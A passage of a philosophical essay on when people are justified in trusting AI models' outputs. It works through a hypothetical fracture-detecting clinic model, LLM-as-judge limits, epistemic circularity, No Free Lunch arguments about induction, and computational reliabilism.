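Dorner and colleagues also measured the correlations on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and MT-Bench, on which experts compare pairs of chatbot replies. With right-or-wrong scores, the multiplier stayed below two, often well below, except when the best models of the time judged a much weaker one, LLaMA2-7B, on MMLU. Those models are now old, but the theorem is about how the judge compares with the model it judges, so it applies equally to a new model graded by one no better than itself.

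A better judge can save more. If it makes half as many mistakes as the judged model, the limit rises to four. Grading is also sometimes easier than the original task, as it would be if the clinic's second model had a CT scan as well as the X-ray.

A weak judge can even reverse a ranking. Suppose the clinic's old model is right on 80% of X-rays, and the director uses it to compare two new ones. Both new models are right wherever the old one is, but one is right on 90% overall and the other on 95%. The old model agrees with the 90% model on 90% of X-rays, the 80% that both get right and the 10% that both get wrong. It agrees with the 95% model on only 85%. The better model gets the lower score because it is right on more of the X-rays that the old model gets wrong. Dorner and colleagues found a milder case on MMLU, where LLaMA3-70B got the order of the ten best models badly wrong even though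 it was right on 79% of the questions.

The judge may also favour certain kinds of answer. Research that Dorner and colleagues summarise found that language models rate their own outputs above those of other models, and prefer long answers and lists regardless of quality. Asking the judge again can expose random variation in its verdicts, but not a preference that affects all of them.

Whether a judge model's preference for longer answers is a mistake depends on what people compare it with. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) corrected judges for this preference. On Nectar, a dataset in which GPT-4 had ranked seven answers to each prompt, the correction lowered the judge's success rate at finding the top two from 0.58 to 0.52. But GPT-4 itself rewards detail, so this result can't show whether the longer answers were better or both models just favour them. Human scores can help to settle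 the question. In SummEval, a collection of summaries, people also gave longer summaries higher marks, and the correction again made the judge worse. The correction helped on LLMBar, where the human verdicts didn't favour length.

Grading can be partly circular even when it starts from human scores. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) compared model judges with reference scores for 54 directories of code. Human experts had scored 15 of them, and a model calibrated against those experts had scored the other 39. All the models came from one family. The paper acknowledges that its agreement figures therefore mostly measure agreement with another model's scores, and that it can't distinguish faults of model judges in general from faults of this family.

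A second model gives the clinic a partly independent check to the extent that it catches the first model's mistakes. A copy of the first model catches none, and a model trained on the first model's labels may catch few. The director can't assume that a different developer's model will do better, since both models may have learned from similar X-rays. She can test the second model on the 15 X-rays that the first got wrong in Carla's test. If it repeats only one of those mistakes, its disagreements with the first model are worth a doctor's attention, but if it repeats 14, its agreement is almost no evidence that the first model is right.

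## Where could the first justification of reliability come from?

Carla can use follow-up scans to find out whether a second model repeats the first one's mistakes. But the scans are a source too, and so are the eyesight, memory and induction that her test also relied on. The clinic could check the radiologists' readings of the scans against what surgeons saw when operating on some of the broken wrists, but then it would be relying on the surgeons' eyesight.

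Her test is not circular, because she uses the model's labels without believing any of them. Each premise has the form "the model labelled X-ray 12 'fracture', and X-ray 12 shows a fracture". She gets the first half from the screen and the second half from the follow-up scan. If the model also wrote the reports on the follow-up scans, both halves would come from the model, and her test would be no better evidence of the model's reliability than the copied log.

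### Sources that nobody can test without using them

Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, considers attempts to test perception in the same way. Someone believes that there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window. Another person who checks by looking is relying on perception too. So is anyone who checks with a camera, because someone has to look at the photographs. Even a science of birds advanced enough to work out where the goldfinch must have been would rest on observations. Nor does it help that people who trust their senses make successful predictions, or that different observers usually agree, because people find out about both by looking and listening.

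Alston calls a source basic if any otherwise good argument for its reliability must use premises drawn from that source. He finds it plausible that perception, memory, introspection, and deductive and inductive reasoning are all basic. He doesn't claim to have proved this, since he hasn't examined every possible argument.

Suppose someone takes a large sample of perceptual beliefs, finds that 97% are true, and concludes that perception is reliable. She has to rely on perception to accept her premises, which Alston calls epistemic circularity. The argument isn't logically circular, because its conclusion isn't one of its premises.

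Alston argues that an epistemically circular argument for the reliability of perception can still justify its conclusion if, as dogmatists hold, experience can justify the premises without prior justification for thinking perception reliable. Some object that this prior justification is required. Alston replies that if experience must be backed by a justified belief that such experiences are reliable, then the combination of experience and belief must be backed by a justified belief that the combination is reliable, and so on without end. The demand has to stop somewhere, and he sees no reason why it shouldn't stop with experience alone.

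This doesn't rescue White's series of colour cards, because White's record of the cards could not have shown any errors. The record in the goldfinch case could have, because one person checks another's belief by taking a second look and may get a different result. Even so, it wouldn't reveal an illusion that affects everyone.

Alston accepts that, at least in practice, such an argument can't rationally convince someone who doesn't already trust the source. A person also can't show that every premise she relies on is justified. To show that her perceptual beliefs are justified, she would need a principle about when such beliefs are justified. To defend that principle, she would have to show that she is justified in thinking perception reliable, which is what she set out to show. If Alston is right, Carla can be justified in trusting her test even though she can't justify everything it rests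 on.

### Are most possible sequences friendly to induction?

Once Carla has asked whether induction is reliable, White's reliability principle requires her to be justified in believing that it is. White tries to supply a justification that doesn't use induction. As Barnett and Li retell his argument, he asks us to imagine we are apprentice demons who must build a world in which induction fails. For simplicity, the world is a sequence of 0s and 1s, which might stand for days with and without a sunrise. An inductive reasoner sees one digit at a time and may either predict the next or decline to.

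To defeat someone who predicts by induction, we should avoid regular sequences such as 00000000 and 01010101, because she will soon spot the pattern. A sequence with no pattern won't work either, since she will make no predictions and therefore no mistakes. We have to build up a pattern and then break it. But 0000000000000001 gives her a long run of successes before her only mistake, and if we break the pattern at regular intervals, as in 0000111100001111, she will eventually notice the intervals. Induction does badly on some sequences, but they seem to be rare. By contrast, 00000000 easily defeats a gambler who always bets on the digit that has come up less often.

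White concludes that friendly sequences far outnumber unfriendly ones. If every possible sequence is equally likely, the real one is more likely to be friendly than unfriendly, and we can work this out without any experience of the world.

Barnett and Li point out that a fair roulette wheel, half red and half black, meets White's assumption exactly, because every sequence of reds and blacks is equally likely. If his conclusion followed, people could expect to make money at an even-odds wheel by applying induction to past spins. They can't, so his argument must be flawed.

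### Why every rule has the same record

*The No Free Lunch Theorem* proves that White's assumption defeats his conclusion. Schurz adapts a result from machine learning, in which a prediction rule is anything that predicts the next event from the events so far. The strong version of the theorem covers rules that always give a definite prediction, 0 or 1. If all event sequences of a given length are equally likely, all such rules have the same chance of getting any given number of predictions right.

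One such rule predicts whichever digit has come up more often so far, and predicts 1 at the start and after a tie. For sequences of three digits, it does as follows, with H for a hit and M for a miss:

| Sequence | The majority rule predicts | Record | Hits | Hits for the opposite rule | Hits for "always 1" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | 111 | HHH | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 110 | 111 | HHM | 2 | 1 | 2 |
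| 101 | 111 | HMH | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 100 | 111 | HMM | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 011 | 101 | MMH | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 010 | 101 | MMM | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 001 | 100 | MHM | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 000 | 100 | MHH | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Each of the eight possible records appears exactly once. Schurz shows that this happens with every rule and every length:

1. Choose any rule and any record of hits and misses.
2. The rule makes its first prediction before any event has occurred. If the record starts with a hit, the first event must match that prediction, and if it starts with a miss, the first event must be the other digit. So only one first event fits the record.
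3. The rule's second prediction depends only on the first event. We now know both that prediction and whether it was a hit, so only one second event fits. The same reasoning applies to every later event.
4. Therefore each record belongs to exactly one sequence.

The number of sequences on which a rule gets k predictions right out of n is therefore the number of records with k hits, which is n! / (k!(n − k)!). There are 2ⁿ sequences in all, so with equal weights:

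Pr(k hits) = n! / (k!(n − k)! × 2ⁿ)

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, give the example of someone who predicts on three mornings whether his oatmeal will be tasty. He could face seven different histories (none yet, two after one morning and four after two), and he can respond to each in two ways, so there are 2⁷ = 128 possible prediction rules. If all sequences of outcomes are equally likely, every rule has the same chances of 0, 1, 2 and 3 correct predictions: 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8. In general, the chance of k correct predictions out of n is the same as the chance of k heads in n tosses of a fair coin.

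### Rules that stop after a mistake

White could reply that his reasoner sometimes declines to predict, while the strong theorem covers only rules that never do. Declining changes the spread of a rule's results, since a rule that never predicted anything would never do well or badly, but it doesn't change the average. Barnett and Li give a rule one point for each correct prediction, subtract one for each mistake, and give zero when it declines. Whenever a rule predicts, half of the sequences that fit the events so far make it right and half make it wrong, so each prediction adds nothing to the expected score. Schurz proves a similar weak theorem for rules that may predict any number between 0 and 1, counting a declined prediction as 0.5.

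Barnett and Li explain why White's argument seemed so convincing with a rule they call "Fool Me Once". It predicts 0 until a 1 occurs, and then makes no more predictions. For three digits, the results are:

| Sequences | Probability | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 100, 101, 110, 111 | 1/2 | −1 |
| 010, 011 | 1/4 | +1 − 1 = 0 |
| 001 | 1/8 | +1 + 1 − 1 = +1 |
| 000 | 1/8 | +3 |

Its expected score is (−1 × 1/2) + (0 × 1/4) + (1 × 1/8) + (3 × 1/8) = 0.

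No demon could bring this rule's score below −1, however long the sequence, while a long run of 0s would give it a very high score. It therefore has the feature that impressed White about induction, but it is no better than guessing. Its large gains on a few sequences offset its small loss on half of all sequences. Barnett and Li call such rules shy, because they stop predicting after they fail.

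Barnett and Li also tested a majority rule, which makes no prediction after a tie, on all 32 sequences of five binary digits. Its best score was +4 and its worst only −2, but it scored negatively on 16 sequences and positively on 12. White is right that sequences very friendly to induction outnumber equally unfriendly ones, but this doesn't raise the average score.

White may have had in mind a family of inductive rules, one for each length of pattern. The majority rule gets every digit of 01010101 wrong, but a rule that looks for repeated pairs gets them all right. The pair rule fails on 10011001, where a rule that looks for repeated blocks of four would succeed. Perhaps there are more sequences on which at least one inductive rule succeeds than sequences on which at least one counter-inductive rule does. Schurz suspects that this is false as well, but he couldn't prove it. Even if it were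 true, it would help a forecaster little, because no single rule succeeds on every sequence where some inductive rule does.

### What equal weights assume

These results give every sequence equal weight, which already assumes that the past is no evidence about the future, so they don't show that induction is no better than guessing in the real world. Suppose Carla writes 1 for each X-ray that the model labelled correctly and 0 for each one it got wrong, and 285 of her 300 digits are 1s. Half of the possible continuations of her sequence begin with a 1 and half with a 0. If all continuations are equally likely, she should give the model a 50% chance of being right about the next X-ray. The chance would still be 50% if the model had been wrong 285 times.

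Carla could instead give equal weight to each possible total of correct labels. With three X-rays, the model can get 0, 1, 2 or 3 right, so each total has a probability of 1/4. The sequence 111 is the only one with a total of three, so it has the whole 1/4, while 110, 101 and 011 split the 1/4 for a total of two equally and have 1/12 each. After two correct labels, a third correct label is therefore three times as likely as a mistake, so its probability is 3/4. On this assumption, 285 correct labels out of 300 give Carla an expected reliability of about 0.947, the same as when she treated every reliability from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

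Schurz thinks that none of these weightings is objectively more natural than the others, since each is biased in some way. If he is right, treating possibilities as equally likely can neither justify nor discredit induction, because the result depends on which possibilities we count.

Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, denies that the theorems depend on believing in equal weights. Wolpert, who proved the original versions, regards equal weights as a mathematical tool. He points out that people can also weight the possibilities unequally, and that every method still does equally well when averaged over all the ways of doing so. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this only moves the problem up a level, because Wolpert now needs a reason to give all the weightings equal weight. Wolpert also notes that statistical physics has had great success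 with equal weights on patterns rather than on frequencies. But physicists learned of that success from experience, so it can't justify assuming equal weights before having any experience.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald defend a weaker result that requires no weights. For any rule that uses only the data, there are circumstances in which it does badly and another rule does well. For example, the majority rule gets 010 entirely wrong, while its opposite gets it entirely right. So we can't prove that any such rule must succeed. White wanted to show only that induction probably succeeds, but for that he needs a weighting he can defend.

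### Other ways to justify induction

An externalist can say that Carla doesn't need a proof that induction is reliable, as long as it is. Schurz finds this unacceptable, because counter-induction or clairvoyance could then be justified as well. Wright objects that externalism only describes a welcome possibility. If our methods are reliable, we may know a great deal, but this doesn't put us in a position to claim that they are reliable.

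Schurz's own solution is to show that a method is the best available, whether or not it is reliable. His method, meta-induction, applies induction to other prediction methods. It averages their predictions, weighting each method according to how well it has done so far. Suppose it gives the clinic's model a weight of 0.6 and a radiologist 0.4. If the model predicts a fracture and the radiologist doesn't, meta-induction predicts 0.6, which scores 0.6 if the bone is broken and 0.4 if it isn't. Schurz reports a proof that, in the long run, meta-induction does at least as well as the best method available to it, whatever happens, even if one of the methods is clairvoyant or the success rates never stabilize.

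In a second step, meta-induction favours ordinary induction to the extent that it has been the most successful method so far. Schurz argues that this appeal to past success isn't circular, because the proof about meta-induction doesn't rely on induction.

Wolpert objects that the guarantee only compares methods head to head. Suppose that method A gets nine more hits than method B on one of ten sequences, and one fewer on each of the other nine. A's worst shortfall against B is then much smaller than B's against A, but if all ten sequences are equally likely, the two methods have the same expected success. Wolpert argues that under standard Bayesian decision theory, the smaller shortfall is no reason to prefer A. He adds that the guarantee weakens as the number of competing methods grows.

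Schurz can answer that equal weights give a probability of zero to all the infinite sequences on which meta-induction has an advantage. Someone who has no reason to accept those weights can still value a guarantee that she won't end up behind. But the guarantee doesn't show that meta-induction is reliable. If every available method is right half the time, so is meta-induction. Schurz says he keeps White's principle, but that principle requires justification for believing that a method is reliable, and being the best of several poor methods doesn't provide that justification.

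Wright uses "entitlement" for a right to accept something without evidence. He thinks we may need entitlements because evidence supports a conclusion only given other things we already accept. If a bright light outside your bedroom window wakes you up, whether it is evidence of a full moon or of a car's headlights may depend on what you know about the moon and the position of your room. Similarly, Wright thinks that seeming to see a hand supports "here is a hand" only if you may already accept that there is a material world which the senses reveal. If you could justify accepting this only through what you see and touch, your justification would be circular. An entitlement to accept it would avoid the circle. Wright compares entitlements to welfare benefits, which people receive without having to work for them. One might also claim an entitlement to assume that the future will resemble the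 past. But a counter-inductivist could claim an entitlement to assume the opposite, so we would need a way to tell which assumptions qualify.

Enoch and Schechter offer such a test in their account of indispensable methods. A person is justified in using a basic method if she can succeed in a rationally required project by using it, and can't succeed if it doesn't work. They draw on Hans Reichenbach's story of a blind man lost in the mountains, who feels a path with his stick. The path may take him to safety or over a cliff, but following it is his only chance. They argue that people's attempts to make sense of the world will likewise fail if inferring the best explanation of what they observe doesn't work.

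Enoch and Schechter consider the objection that this is only a practical justification. The blind man has a good reason to follow the path, but they agree that he isn't justified in believing that it leads to safety. Still, they think basic methods can be justified in the sense that matters for belief, because someone who relies on a method she can't do without is believing responsibly. If they are right, people could use perception and induction without first being justified in thinking them reliable, as Alston's argument requires, and then use them to gather evidence of their reliability. The evidence would be epistemically circular, but on Alston's view it could still justify people in thinking these methods reliable, and those people would then meet White's condition.

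Sterkenburg and Grünwald give up looking for a single assumption that justifies all induction. They follow Elliott Sober, who argued that every induction needs some assumption, but not necessarily the same one. They point out that many learning algorithms take as input both the data and a set of candidate rules chosen by the user. We can then ask whether the algorithm does well relative to those candidates.

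For example, suppose that Carla tests five finished models from different companies on the same 300 X-rays, and the clinic buys the one with the fewest errors. Assume that the 300 are a random sample of the clinic's X-rays, and that none of the companies trained its model on them. A standard result, which Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite, then limits how much worse her choice can be, on average, than the best of the five:

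expected error rate of the chosen model − error rate of the best model ≤ √(ln 5 / (2 × 300)) ≈ 0.05

If she chose the model with the most errors, the same mathematics would show that she could expect to be within five percentage points of the worst. So she has a reason to prefer the model with the fewest errors, even though all rules do equally well on average over all possible sequences.

The result assumes that the tested X-rays resemble future ones, and it doesn't show that any of the five models is good. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that such assumptions need their own justification, and that tracing it back soon leads to the general problem of induction. They also warn that the learning method is much harder to separate from the set of candidates with deep neural networks. This makes a developer's way of training such a network harder to justify, but it matters less to Carla, who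 is choosing between finished models.

### Which answer covers the clinic's model?

The clinic's model isn't a basic source, because Carla can argue that it is reliable without believing any of its labels. This suggests a reason to require prior justification of reliability for models but not for eyesight, even if both are reliable. It is reasonable to ask for independent evidence about the model because such evidence is available. If perception and induction are basic, nobody could have independent evidence of their reliability.

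But being impossible to check can't be enough to exempt a source, because a medium who reports only on the afterlife may be impossible to check too. Enoch and Schechter's account would exclude her, since people can make sense of the world without a medium. It would also exclude the clinic's model, because doctors treated broken wrists long before such models existed. A nurse in a remote clinic with no radiologist is more like the blind man, since she may have nothing to go on except the model's flag. Having nothing else may be a good reason to splint the wrist, but it doesn't justify her in believing that the bone is broken. And unlike the blind man, who can't test his path before he follows it, she could test the model by sending 50 old X-rays to a hospital and comparing the hospital's readings with the model's labels.

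Entitlement doesn't suit the model much better. A flag is evidence of a fracture only if the model is working, just as seeming to see a hand is evidence of a hand only if there is a material world. In one of Wright's more ordinary examples, animals that look like zebras are evidence of zebras only if they aren't cleverly disguised mules. But the reason for accepting an entitlement to believe in the material world was that any evidence for it would be circular, whereas a zookeeper can examine the animals and Carla can test the model. If Ben were entitled to trust the good model without any evidence, it is hard to see why he wouldn't be equally entitled to trust the coin-tosser.

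Meta-induction and the comparison of five models apply to the clinic, but both require someone to find out which bones were really broken. Meta-induction can't give the model a suitable weight until it has a record of right and wrong labels, and Carla can't count errors without scans.

Scepticism about induction is therefore not a special problem for models. Someone who doubts that 300 past X-rays are evidence about the next one should also doubt a radiologist, who learned her job from past X-rays. Answering the sceptic would allow Carla to generalise from her sample, but it wouldn't be enough to justify Ben's trust in the model, because he has no sample.

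Independent checks may be harder to find for other models. Suppose a later model reports cracks too fine for any scan or surgeon to detect. Carla could still test it on larger cracks, or see whether the patients it flags take longer to recover. But she would need some reason to think that a model that is accurate on large cracks is also accurate on fine ones, and that slow recovery indicates a crack rather than something else the model has detected.

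## Can an opaque model be credited with reliability from the outside?

To find out whether a model has detected a fine crack or something else, Carla might try to look inside it and see how it reached its label. This is hard, because a modern model goes through more steps than anyone could follow. The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls such processes epistemically opaque. Perhaps nobody can be justified in believing the result of such a process, or perhaps people can judge the model from the outside, as Carla did with her 300 X-rays.

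### What makes a model opaque

Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to someone at a given time if she does not then know every element of it that matters to justifying the result. It is essentially opaque to her if, given her nature, she could not know them all. Humphreys contrasts computations with mathematical proofs, which mathematicians can go through line by line, and attributes the difference to speed. If a computer worked slowly enough, a person could in principle examine each step, but the computer would then be useless. Suppose the clinic's model carries out a billion multiplications for each X-ray. Someone who checked one per second without stopping would need almost 32 years to check a single label.

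Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, distinguish two sources of opacity. A person may have no access to the steps of a computation because the computer discards them as it goes. Or she may have access but be unable to survey the steps, that is, to check them all in a finite time. Opacity also depends on the person. Someone who understands a computer's circuits can justify every step of a program that prints "hello world", but no training would enable her to do this for the X-ray model. If justification required surveying the steps, hardly anyone would be justified in believing the results of computational science.

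### Showing how the output was computed

One response is to make models more transparent. *Beyond Transparency* (Durán, 2026) describes the view behind this response, that a person is justified in believing an output if someone has shown, directly or indirectly, how the algorithm arrived at it, and she has reasons to believe the algorithm did arrive at it that way. One of the paper's examples is LIME, a method that uses a much simpler model to imitate a complicated model's behaviour around a single case. If the original model predicts that a patient has flu, LIME might list sneezing and headache as counting for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as counting against it. A similar tool at the clinic could highlight the part of the X-ray that most affected the label.

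Highlighting the parts of an image that a model relied on can expose serious faults. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) mentions a model that was supposed to tell huskies from wolves but relied on snow in the background. Highlighting the snow would show what had gone wrong, just as highlighting the space above patients' shoulders would have warned the hospital with the Covid model.

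But knowing how a model computed its output is not enough to show that the model is reliable. A program that labels X-rays by coin toss is transparent, since anyone can follow its only step, but its labels are worthless. An advocate of transparency could also require the steps to be a good way of finding fractures, but then she needs a reason to think that they are. If LIME highlights a dark line across the bone, Carla still has to find out how often such lines are fractures. She also has to trust LIME's explanation, because it comes from a simple model that only approximates the original.

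### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Formanek respond to opacity by adapting Goldman's process reliabilism to computer simulations. On their theory, computational reliabilism, a belief about a simulation's results is justified if it comes from a reliable simulation, even if nobody can survey the steps. They name four sources from which researchers can credit a simulation with reliability:

1. Verification and validation. Researchers verify that the program correctly solves the equations it was written to solve, and validate its results against measurements.
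2. Robustness analysis. Researchers build several different models and see whether they give the same result.
3. A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations, which tells researchers which techniques have worked before.
4. Expert knowledge, which Durán and Formanek consider a rather weak source by itself.

Durán and Formanek illustrate robustness analysis with two simulations of a flu epidemic. One followed individual people in Italy, and the other followed populations linked by travel. The simulations agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, although the share of people infected was 5% to 10% larger in one. Durán and Formanek take this agreement as a good reason to believe the timing. But both simulations started from the same initial conditions, so an error in those conditions could have made both wrong, just as two X-ray models can make the same mistakes.

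Durán later extended the theory to other algorithms, including machine learning. In his 2026 chapter, a person is justified in believing an output if and only if a reliable algorithmic system generated it, and a system is reliable if its outputs are true most of the time. For a system to be reliable, people must have designed, coded and maintained it in accordance with what he calls reliability indicators. The 2018 definition had only "if". With "only if" added, even an excellent test can't justify Carla in believing a bad model's labels. A preprint of the chapter, Durán's *Beyond transparency* (2025), had "algorithm" instead of "algorithmic system", which also covers the people and practices around the program.

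Durán understands reliability as a propensity and not merely a track record. Following Alston, he counts a method as reliable if it would usually give good results over an appropriate range of cases. A coin-tossing program has a 1 in 32 chance of labelling its first five X-rays correctly. If it does, it has a perfect record without the propensity. The clinic's model has no record there on the day it arrives, but it may already have the propensity. Nobody can observe a propensity directly, so the clinic has to look for signs of it.

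Durán sorts his indicators into three types. The first is technical performance, which covers how people collect data, test the system and handle errors. Carla's test belongs here, and so would a developer's check that no patient's X-rays appear in both the training and test data. Such indicators can also count against a system. Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients overdoses after its makers failed to test the software thoroughly. Its error messages were cryptic, and it had no backup mechanism to prevent a software fault from causing harm.

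The second type concerns how well people have built scientific concepts and expertise into the system. For the clinic's model, it matters whether the developer counted hairline cracks as fractures, and whether radiologists labelled the training pictures. Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments, succeeded in the American market, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched or nearly matched the local doctors' judgement. Durán thinks differences in local practice help explain this, and concludes that a system may be reliable only locally, although a mismatch doesn't by itself show that the doctors were right.

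Durán calls the third type the social construction of reliability, meaning the debates, replications and trials through which communities accept or reject a system. Other hospitals might publish their own results with the clinic's model, or radiologists might argue about whether it should read X-rays of bones with metal pins. Durán's main example is BenevolentAI, which researchers used to identify the arthritis drug baricitinib as a treatment for Covid. Other scientists objected that the drug could weaken patients' defences against viruses. The researchers largely accepted this concern, and later laboratory tests supported their belief in the drug.

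Durán says the first two types are each necessary but not sufficient. He doesn't say how to weigh indicators that conflict. If Carla's test goes well but the developer won't reveal who labelled the training pictures, she has to decide for herself how much that matters.

### A suspiciously accurate classifier

In 2016, the computer scientists Wu and Zhang trained a neural network to sort ID photos into "criminal" and "non-criminal". Of just over 1,850 photos, about 1,120 showed people with no convictions, and the rest showed people wanted for or convicted of crimes. The network's "area under the curve" was 0.954. This is the chance that it ranks a random photo from the criminal group as more likely to show a criminal than a random photo from the other group, though Durán takes it to mean that the network was right about 95% of the time. Wu and Zhang also retrained the network on randomly assigned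 labels, to rule out that it had merely learned quirks of its training photos. Its accuracy fell to 48%, roughly what guessing would achieve.

Durán holds that Wu and Zhang had no justification for believing that someone was a criminal based on facial traits, however accurate their network was. Who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, but the network used only faces. He calls this approach "just a bunch of data analysis". In his 2025 article, he says that the network's reliability rested on the wrong type of indicator. Its developers relied on technical performance, but they also needed an account of what criminality is and what causes it. He adds in the chapter that developers can manufacture high accuracy by choosing data and settings carefully, though he has no evidence that Wu and Zhang manipulated their results.

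"However accurate" is a strange phrase for a reliabilist to use. Durán defines reliability as producing outputs that are true most of the time. A network that would label people correctly 95% of the time wherever anyone used it would meet that definition, so he would need to explain why the lack of a theory of crime still matters.

A simpler objection is that the network's score gives little reason to expect it to do as well elsewhere. Wu and Zhang tried to allow for differences in lighting, angle and clothing, but the two groups of photos may have differed in other ways, as the Covid hospital's two collections did. The mix of people also matters, as it does at the clinic. If the network labelled 95% of each group correctly, about 93% of its "criminal" labels would be right in the photo collection, but only 16% would be right in a town where 1 person in 100 is a criminal. A reliabilist can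 therefore value knowledge about crime as evidence of how accurate the network will be on new people.

### What are the indicators for?

If reliability alone justifies a belief, it is unclear why the theory needs indicators. Some indicators help make a model reliable. For example, a developer who adds pictures from the old scanner to the training data may improve the model's labels for that scanner. Others are reasons to believe that a model is reliable. Carla's test, for instance, gives her evidence about the model's reliability without improving the model.

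If indicators count only because they make models reliable, Ana is justified as long as the developer did good work, even if she knows nothing about it. The theory is then as externalist as Goldman's, but it doesn't help Ben with his question. If people need the indicators as reasons, Ana isn't justified until she has some. Carla already has some, so she can satisfy White's reliability principle. But then the theory isn't purely externalist, because the model's reliability wouldn't be enough for justification.

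A possible intermediate position is that the model's reliability justifies Ana, while the indicators enable Carla to show that Ana is justified. This position relies on Alston's distinction between being justified and justifying, and it fits Durán's definition. Ben could then be justified without being able to tell that he is, but White's principle would still count against him.

Durán doesn't make clear which of these he means. In the preprint, he writes that indicators have a "reliability-conferring property" and declines to discuss its nature. In the published chapter, he writes that they either have such a property or "function as means for conferring reliability", and that he doesn't want to make a strong metaphysical commitment. He compares them to what makes a microscope reliable, which includes the laws of optics behind its design, the observer's knowledge and a scientific community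 that can assess the observer's reports. The optics help make the microscope work, but other scientists' approval of an observation doesn't make the lens sharper, so their approval looks more like evidence of reliability.

Durán and Formanek are more explicit in their 2018 paper, where they discuss the principle that a method can yield justified beliefs only if the method is itself justified. They apply this principle to the methods by which researchers credit a simulation with reliability, but not to the simulation's results. On their view, a researcher who thinks a verification procedure is reliable must give reasons. They add this demand because they think Goldman's theory can't explain why scientists validate anything. But each source of reliability must then be shown to be reliable too, and they admit in a footnote that they can't say where this chain ends. The regress that threatened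 the prior-justification requirement therefore arises again, one step later. They could perhaps stop it at perception and induction, if people may rely on those without prior justification.

Durán's 2025 article, which answers Humphreys's objection about rare but serious errors, also fits the view that indicators are evidence. Suppose a face-recognition system has an excellent record but misidentifies one suspect in a criminal case. Its success rate hardly changes, but Humphreys thinks people may now have grounds to stop regarding it as reliable. Durán replies that they should first find out whether the error was random. If the system makes the same serious error when rerun under similar conditions, the error is probably systematic.

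This test wouldn't help the clinic much. Its model presumably gives the same label whenever it reads the same X-ray, so all 50 of its mistakes per 1,000 X-rays would recur, including those reliabilists are prepared to tolerate. More usefully, Durán also traces serious errors to inadequate, incorrect or missing indicators. NarxCare, a prescription-monitoring system, wrongly flagged a patient for drug misuse because her pets' medicines were listed under her name. Nobody who credited the system with reliability had considered whether it could tell her medicines from her pets'. Throughout, Durán asks when people should revise their assessment of a system, which depends on what they have reason to believe about it.

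In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) state that indicators provide evidence that a process is reliable, but they define a person as justified in accepting an output if and only if the process is reliable. Together, these claims put them closest to the position in between. Ana can be justified without knowing of any indicators, but anyone who wants to establish that she is justified needs them.

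### The people who use the model

Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, call computational reliabilism a hybrid of externalism and internalism. They think it should be a hybrid because they see it as a guide for people who have to decide which systems to trust. They argue that it needs to say more about those people.

They first object to calling a computation reliable by itself, since the whole process by which a person forms a belief has to be reliable. If a robot's screen shows "door, 100%", a novice may conclude that there is certainly a door, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more careful. At the clinic, suppose that 60 of the 230 flags come from the old scanner and only 30 of those are right, while 160 of the 170 flags from the new scanner are right. A doctor who believes every flag will be right 83% of the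 time, but one who uses the same model and believes only the new scanner's flags will be right 94% of the time.

One of Durán's own examples supports this objection. A neural network predicted, with statistical accuracy, that pneumonia patients with asthma were at low risk, but these patients' outcomes reflected the particular care they had received. A doctor who assumed that everyone had received the same care could wrongly conclude that asthma made pneumonia less dangerous. Durán accepts in his 2025 article that the process includes more than the algorithm, but Schmidt and Blatt complain that he doesn't work out the consequences.

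They next argue that how reliable a process must be depends on the moral stakes. Someone who drives past a long queue at the bank on Friday may seem to know that it will open on Saturday if a mistake would cost her a small fine, but not if a mistake would be disastrous. By the same reasoning, a flag that is 83% likely to be right might be good enough for one decision at the clinic but not for another. Philosophers disagree about whether stakes affect knowledge and justification or only what people should do.

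Schmidt and Blatt argue that a theory meant to guide action must require an internal justification, meaning reasons that the person acting can give. They discuss KIARA, a project to develop a rescue robot. A police officer who sends the robot into a suspected bomb laboratory can't check the work of what may be hundreds of developers, but she can't responsibly assume that the robot works. She will usually need a certificate from an institution that has assessed both the robot and the training of its users. Training matters because the robot's radiation map is designed to detect radiation from solid objects, and an officer who doesn't know this could wrongly believe that a contaminated room is safe.

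This brings back some transparency, because the certifiers need what Schmidt and Blatt call a construction model. It lists the system's main parts, the crucial design choices, the problems its developers foresaw and what they did about them. The philosopher Ramón Alvarado likewise argues that people need to know something about a system's inner workings to understand what errors to expect. Ferrario and colleagues reply that such knowledge can support the case for reliability but is often optional.

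An externalist could accept all of this advice about certificates and still hold that reliability justifies belief, because Schmidt and Blatt's argument depends on the theory being a guide to action. But a clinic's director does need such a guide. Telling her to believe the model's flags if the model is reliable is like telling Weiner's bowler to knock down all the pins. She can't follow the advice unless she can find out whether the model is reliable.

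### When the doctor and the model work together

Ferrario and colleagues also judge the person and the model together. Complementarity occurs when a person using a model makes fewer errors than either would alone, and they propose treating it as one more indicator of technical performance. On their account, a patient is justified in believing the joint result if and only if the doctor and model together form a reliable process. That process can be reliable even if the model alone is not, provided the doctor catches enough of its mistakes.

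Suppose the clinic records the following mistakes on 1,000 X-rays:

| | 800 adults | 200 children | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Model alone | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Doctor using the model | 15 | 15 | 30 |

Overall, the doctor and the model do better together than either does alone. For children, however, the clinic would do better with the model alone. Ferrario and colleagues therefore ask for separate results for relevant groups of patients.

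They describe complementarity as "evidential rather than constitutive", meaning that it is evidence that the process is reliable but doesn't make it reliable. Complementarity isn't necessary for reliability, because a doctor who always followed a perfect model would be perfectly reliable without improving on it. It isn't sufficient either. If a doctor is wrong 45% of the time and a model 40%, they achieve complementarity if their joint decisions are wrong 38% of the time, which is still too often to count as reliable.

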